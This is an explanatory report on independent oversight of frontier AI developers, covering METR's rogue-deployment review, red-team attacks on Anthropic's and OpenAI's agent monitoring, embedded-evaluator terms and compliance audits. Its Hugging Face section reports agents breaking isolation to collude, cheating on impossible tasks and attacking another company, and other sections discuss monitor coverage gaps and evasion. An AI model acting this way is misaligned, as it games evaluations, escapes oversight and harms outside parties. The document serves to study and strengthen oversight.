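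Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt at such a review, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

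METR sent each company a private report, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the whole public report, which gave METR more freedom than it had in some earlier evaluations. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its information for publication. Four companies stayed, and readers can't know whether others joined and left. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so if companies used this option, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

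METR is unusually frank about the other compromises. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a high bar for disputing what companies removed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. A government can use such an assessment to judge how worried to be about the industry in general, but it is much less useful for checking whether a particular company's safeguards match the company's description of them.

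### Three weeks inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers can also attack the safeguards directly. In early 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available throughout, according to 4o4-ai's account of METR's post. Anthropic had described many of these systems in its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which METR had reviewed on paper, so Rein was also testing the report's factual basis.

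Rein found several new vulnerabilities, none of which METR judged to severely undermine the main claims of the risk report. METR reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them, but no outside test of the fixes appears to be public. Rein was standing in for a misbehaving AI, but his success is limited evidence of what a model could do, as METR's June 2026 progress report explains (METR, 2026), because nobody monitored his notes and brainstorming. A monitor that could read them would have caught him almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do what he did. That reasoning holds only while models plan in a form that monitors can read. Anthropic received a 26-page report, as Intelligibberish's *METR Finds Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's AI Monitoring Systems* (2026) notes, and the public got a shorter post.

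A similar pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, each sent one researcher. According to the Reuters report *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published in The Straits Times, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

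METR and Redwood examined how much of the activity of OpenAI's agents the company monitored, and whether agents could in principle get around the monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the monitoring could cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or an equally strong model. No outsider could have produced this figure by testing a model. However, it measures only coverage, and a company could make all its traffic eligible for monitoring and still miss the misbehaviour in it. The researchers also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so the results describe the system as it stood when the researchers arrived.

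OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was released to the public on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

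There is good reason to keep the details secret, since an attacker or a future model could use them. But that doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say that OpenAI had removed a passage and give the general reason, which would not have helped an attacker. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports included this information, along with an opinion on whether each removal was fair. The OpenAI pilot may well have done more for the company's security than a published review would have, but it gave outsiders little to use in holding OpenAI to its plan. METR and Redwood say they expect more transparency in future. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

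### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and began working together on ways to pass by cheating. From 11 July about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They apparently did this mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

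Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated agents' behavior from inside OpenAI. OpenAI first planned to host them on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mostly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

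The return visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search to provide 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. To see how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity from the week of the incident. This is a useful way to test whether a company has handed over everything, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the method would miss anything absent from both.

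Most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

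OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions for the investigation. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own systems, its handling of its internal investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat. Some researchers still described earlier behaviour in their interviews, and several said that the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May. A compliance reviewer would want to know who at OpenAI knew this in May and what they did about it, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

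The investigators' public report came out on 26 August. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from it except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Critics objected that such a report isn't independent, because the company under investigation could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. METR partly concedes this. It took no payment, as usual, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff also worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They acknowledge that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

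The objection applies more to what the report leaves out than to what it contains. OpenAI let the investigators publish the unflattering finding that seven hundred agents joined an attack on another company, along with a good deal of detail. OpenAI probably limited the report more by controlling the questions than by controlling the text. An air accident investigator, by contrast, decides what to examine and doesn't need an invitation from the airline. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined the attack, but following that up was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some of the information about how it had trained the main model.

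## Access, independence and the right to publish

Much of what an outside evaluator can publish depends on the terms it accepts before it starts work. OpenAI, for instance, limited the Hugging Face investigation by choosing its questions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside his company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Over the next two months the companies turned these pledges into agreements, with Anthropic giving METR considerably more access than OpenAI gave any evaluator.

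### Strong and weak terms

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company picks the questions, models and dates | The evaluator picks the questions and can follow up on what it finds |
| Systems | Documents and models the company has selected | The code, records and internal messages that an employee doing similar work could use |
| Staff | Only employees the company has approved | Private conversations with anyone willing to talk |
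| Payment | The company pays and decides whether to hire the evaluator again | The money comes from elsewhere |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator does other business with the company, or hopes to | The evaluator has no stake in the company and publishes any ties |
| Publication | The company approves the report | The company can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
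| Redactions | The evaluator must keep quiet about them | The evaluator can disclose them and say whether they were fair |
| Ending | The company can end the work at any time, and the findings stay private | The period is fixed, and the evaluator can publish what it has if the company ends the work early |

Evaluators need both access and the right to publish. If they see only what the company picks, they can say little, even with complete freedom to publish. Testing with full access but no right to publish may help the company repair its safeguards, but it gives customers, courts and regulators nothing to act on. The right to disclose that material was redacted is especially useful because it reveals no company secrets and gives the company a reason to remove less.

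Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. In September they issued a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes the AEF-1 standard.

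No company has to accept these conditions. An evaluator can refuse to work on weaker terms, but then the company may find a less demanding evaluator or do without one. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, accepted limited access to OpenAI and will use the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge how much its findings are worth.

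### The argument over trade secrets

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

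Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that returning evaluators control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports, and said its standard practice is to redact confidential information.

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will reveal trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. For instance, to show that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, an evaluator has to describe the training. Publishing that description may help a competitor, but without it readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

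Better security can ease part of this conflict. AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, defined four levels of assurance for AI audits in its founding framework. It argued that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to answer them. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one recent arrangement. Even with secure access, the company and the evaluator must still agree on what the public may learn.

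### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

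METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and limits of the work, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. This arrangement comes close to the strong version of the terms on staff, publication and redaction.

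The exception for architecture could matter because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To further protect Anthropic's secrets, the embedded team works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, so the six evaluators cannot ask them for help with their findings.

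Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, and the bank cannot remove them.

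In the same announcement Anthropic gave four criteria for an evaluator of frontier models:

- enough expertise to notice when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to share its developers' aims;
- independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational reliance on it;
- access that extends to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work;
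- freedom to publish.

Some of Anthropic's own arrangements fall short of these criteria. The company sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Those in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, and it gets less information than those in the middle tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

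Accenture's work for Anthropic raises a question about independence. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September. Anthropic said then that embedded evaluators could verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments", which is a compliance review. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding evaluation over five years. Anthropic presented Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. That experience may help it find certain problems, but Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so publishing a damaging finding about Claude could hurt those sales and sour relations with an important supplier.

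### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
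| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to that task | Needs approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, red-teaming and safeguards | Details unsettled when announced | Details unsettled when announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
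| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; preliminary agreement on a second test of its monitoring | Samples of model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
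| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators has the stated task of checking whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework. Apollo comes closest to testing the company's own claims. It will assess four claims about the models: that training did not encourage them to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Confirming all four would support OpenAI's safety case but would not show that its leadership consulted the Safety Advisory Group or applied the required safeguards on time.

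The agreements have useful protections. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. Apollo would struggle to prove why OpenAI removed a passage, but it can tell readers how much the removal weakened its conclusions. METR and Redwood were not free to do this in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

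OpenAI controls Apollo's contact with employees much more tightly. It selects the staff Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

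If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo had no access to the relevant records, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited its conclusions. Requiring corroboration is sensible, since a single employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But an evaluator who can check testimony only against records the company has chosen to share depends on the company for both the testimony and the evidence needed to confirm it.

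Transluce has published the most detailed account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

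This arrangement gives the board committee information it could act on, but the public will get much less. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If an evaluator found dangerous behaviour in a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, they could warn the committee but not the public. Transluce does not say what would happen to its findings if OpenAI ended the pilot early.

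### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the agreements as voluntary steps, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the stronger pledge Altman had made on 12 September. He also thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

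Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio) that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, which could show what employees tell each other about a problem.

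METR's assignment is also smaller than the one it proposed. In October METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement was less expansive than METR's proposal. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can check the footnote. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it has more freedom than the footnote alone suggests.

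OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

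Access can be deep without resembling an employee's. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to understate its access, says that access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference very well either, because Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier, when the same standards were missing. OpenAI may still keep Altman's pledge, and Transluce expects broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027. But Altman made the pledge in a social media post, not in the Preparedness Framework, so a reviewer checking compliance with the framework would have no reason to record a breach if OpenAI never keeps it.

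### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator needs employees who are willing to help. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

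Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

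In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders say a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They deny that OpenAI fires anyone for raising concerns, and decline to discuss the details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

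Outsiders can't determine from these statements who is right. The accounts may describe the same conduct, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful could also be breaking a rule about confidential information. Anthropic reduces that danger in its terms with METR by telling employees in advance which few subjects they may not discuss. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, an employee not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the evaluators without OpenAI learning about it.

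Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not pull back completely. The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. If that is accurate, even a contract that allows private interviews may produce few candid ones.

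### Can METR check a company it depends on?

Much of what the public knows about safety inside Anthropic and OpenAI comes from METR, so its independence matters. In September 2026 a critic, SE Gyges, argued that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because of social ties, its staffing and Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access.

METR avoids the conflict of interest that direct payment would create, because the companies give it free access to their models but no money. Its record is also somewhat reassuring. METR published its negative verdict on Anthropic's automated research argument, which it probably would not have done if it were simply protecting the company, and it kept working with Anthropic afterwards.

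These facts don't answer the point about social ties. An evaluator may give people it knows and respects the benefit of the doubt without taking their money, and such a bias is hard to see in a report. It would show up in close calls, such as whether to accept a conclusion with weak supporting evidence, as METR did in that same review. Publishing its staff's past jobs and personal connections would let readers take them into account. METR's confidentiality policy, which covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies, sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation (METR, 2026).

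The point about revocable access is the hardest to answer, and METR partly confirmed it by admitting that the worry about deterring other companies had influenced the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood also edited that report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, which protects a report once it is written, but Anthropic chose METR and can choose another evaluator next time.

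Money makes this problem worse for evaluators that lack METR's standing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in the CNBC report, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Refusing fees protects an evaluator's reputation but forces it to find donors, which limits how many people it can hire to examine companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A fund that all developers had to pay into could support larger teams, if the companies did not decide who received the money.

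### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can avoid most of these terms by testing a public product like any other user. The company cannot choose their questions or redact their findings, but it can close their accounts. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, the signatories complained that companies apply rules against misuse so broadly that safety researchers fear bans or lawsuits.

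A researcher who tests a safeguard often has to do what the safeguard is meant to prevent. To learn whether a model gives advice on making a weapon, the researcher has to ask for it, which the terms of service forbid. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited such research. The companies enforced these terms to varying degrees, often without explaining how, and researchers had no formal way to appeal a suspension. Losing an account can be a serious penalty even without a lawsuit, because a researcher may need the same account for other work.

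Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who developed the proposal behind the letter, called for a legal "safe harbour", in which a company promises not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Both would need some way to tell researchers from malicious users, because anyone caught asking for weapons advice could claim to be doing safety research. A company could require researchers to report what they find and avoid harming others, but if it alone decided who had acted in good faith, it could still punish a researcher for an embarrassing result.

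In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard form, and a shared body would pass reports to every company affected, since a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Without such a channel, researchers may only be able to get a company's attention by embarrassing it in public. In 2024 Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance called these public embarrassments "gotcha" moments.

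Researchers have the most freedom with models whose weights anyone can download, because no company can cut off their access. METR lists its assessments of models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. With closed models, a safe harbour would help outsiders check whether the safeguards on a released product work as the company claims. But it would not let them test unreleased models or read internal test logs, so they would still need the company's permission to investigate something like the July breakout from inside.

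## Deciding whether a plan was followed

Testing a public product can't show whether the company ran its own tests on schedule or consulted the people it had promised to consult. Checking that requires a compliance review. The fullest guide to running one is *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written in 2025 by Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI and thirteen colleagues. They knew of no earlier practical guidance for AI companies, although similar reviews are common in banking, aviation and nuclear power.

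### Six decisions

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that a company could choose as a reviewer: accounting firms, AI evaluation organisations, consultancies, firms that audit ordinary AI products, security companies and law firms. They find that each lacks something. METR and Apollo Research understand the most capable models but had no experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms do such reviews routinely and know how to handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect what they learn, although it could also help a company keep bad findings private. Homewood and colleagues propose a mixed team, in which an accounting firm leads and hires AI specialists for the technical questions.

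The company must also decide what evidence the reviewer may see. Suppose it has promised that a safety group will review the test results before every release. Organisation charts and board minutes would show that the group exists, and approval emails would show that it made a recommendation about a particular model. Interviews and message threads could show whether the group had time to read the results or just approved a decision that others had already made. The test logs would show whether those results were accurate. Each additional kind of evidence supports a firmer conclusion, but it also takes more staff time and exposes more secrets.

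A reviewer can judge compliance by grading each promise in the framework as kept, partly kept or broken. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but two reviewers may grade a vague promise differently. For thorough reviews, Homewood and colleagues instead favour a list of controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release. The controls include naming two employees to oversee the safety case, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. Homewood and colleagues also describe grading each process on a five-level maturity scale, but consider this more than a compliance review needs.

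The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls, which saves time but can miss gaps. Suppose a company has 200 controls and never put 10 of them in place. If the reviewer tests 20, the chance of finding no gap at all is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

About one such review in three would therefore find nothing wrong. If the reviewer tested 60 controls, the chance would fall below 3%.

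A larger sample doesn't help if the controls are too easy to pass. Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write the controls. OpenAI could translate its promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk into a control requiring its advisory group to meet and record a decision. OpenAI would then pass whenever the group did so, however weak the safeguards were. A reviewer should therefore publish the controls, or at least say whether they capture the purpose of the original promise.

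A company can keep the review secret, announce that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the fixes it plans. In the nuclear industry, operators review each other's plants in confidence, though a plant may announce that it has had a review. The public would learn very little about an AI company from such an announcement. A summary is more useful, particularly if the reviewer writes it, because the company then can't pick out the favourable parts.

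If the reviewer finds a breach, the company may carry on as before, or it may delay actions such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it until it complies in key areas or in all areas. Homewood and colleagues suggest naming the actions and the key areas before the review, which makes it harder to play down a bad result afterwards. But they would let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, so it could still avoid a delay by disputing a finding.

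The last decision is when to hold reviews. A company that chooses the dates itself can wait until it expects to do well. Fixed dates prevent this, but staff may follow the rules more carefully for a few weeks around each review and then relax. If reviews come before each major release, staff will probably be most careful when it matters most. Companies are likely to resist this, because a late or critical review could delay the release.

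Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages:

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | The same firm with an AI evaluation organisation | The same firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also records of how staff carry out the plan, and interviews | Also internal messages, system logs and models |
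| Method | Grade the framework's own text | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected customers, industry bodies and governments | The summary, with fuller results for the same groups |
| Response to a breach | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
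| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They consider the first two packages within reach for a leading company's first review. The minimalist package might help a company prepare for a better one, but it offers outsiders almost nothing. A firm with little knowledge of frontier AI would read official documents, and the company would announce that the review had taken place. Even the comprehensive package does not include publishing the detailed report or waiting for full compliance. Annual reviews are also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between February and September 2026, so a yearly review would have reached most of them months after release.

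### The costs, and the danger of a false pass

Giving reviewers access to secrets creates a new way for those secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and making them read documents in a supervised room. Reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and technical staff. Some of that time is needed however narrow the review is, so the burden is greatest for small companies.

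A wrong result can be worse than no review. If a reviewer mistakenly fails a company, the company suffers undeserved bad publicity. If a reviewer mistakenly passes one, customers and the company's board may stop looking for a problem that still exists. Reviewers have a financial reason to pass companies that should fail, because a large AI company is a client they want to keep, and some hope to sell it other services. But a reviewer that many clients rely on could damage its reputation by doing so.

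Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. The company's lawyers have reason to be cautious too, since a report showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions about what staff may say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside evaluators, shows why those instructions need to be clear.

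Checking a commitment is a formality if its wording is so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it. A reviewer can instead report that compliance with that commitment is impossible to determine, and Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to identify every promise that needs a more precise definition. This may be one of the most useful things a first review could do, because readers would learn how much of the framework anyone can check. The company would also find it hard to call the finding unfair, since it wrote the text.

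By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. No company appears to have published the result of a full review since then. Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and the outside reviews described in version 3.0 cover its risk reports, so the earlier commitment may not have survived in the same form. METR's published reviews of those reports assess the company's claims about risk, not its compliance.

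### How much confidence a review can give

Two reviewers might both say that a company monitors its AI agents, even though one read the company's description of the monitoring and the other searched the logs for gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. It uses "audit" to mean a broad examination that verifies a company's safety and security claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Such an audit would cover compliance, the truth of the company's claims and part of the question of adequacy.

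| Level | Access and evidence | What a reader may conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The claims about that system are sound if the company's information was accurate and complete | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole | The company's wider practices match its claims, with fewer assumptions about its honesty | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
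| AAL-3 | A fuller examination of systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions again | The conclusion is stronger, but without AAL-4's guarantee against serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

A company might claim that it monitors everything its agents do. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might study the design of the monitoring system, test a sample that the company supplied and accept the company's word that no other agents were running. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the company's list of agents with its computing records and interview the people who run the agents. But if the company had falsified its records, only an AAL-4 audit would be certain to expose this, and nobody yet knows how to carry one out.

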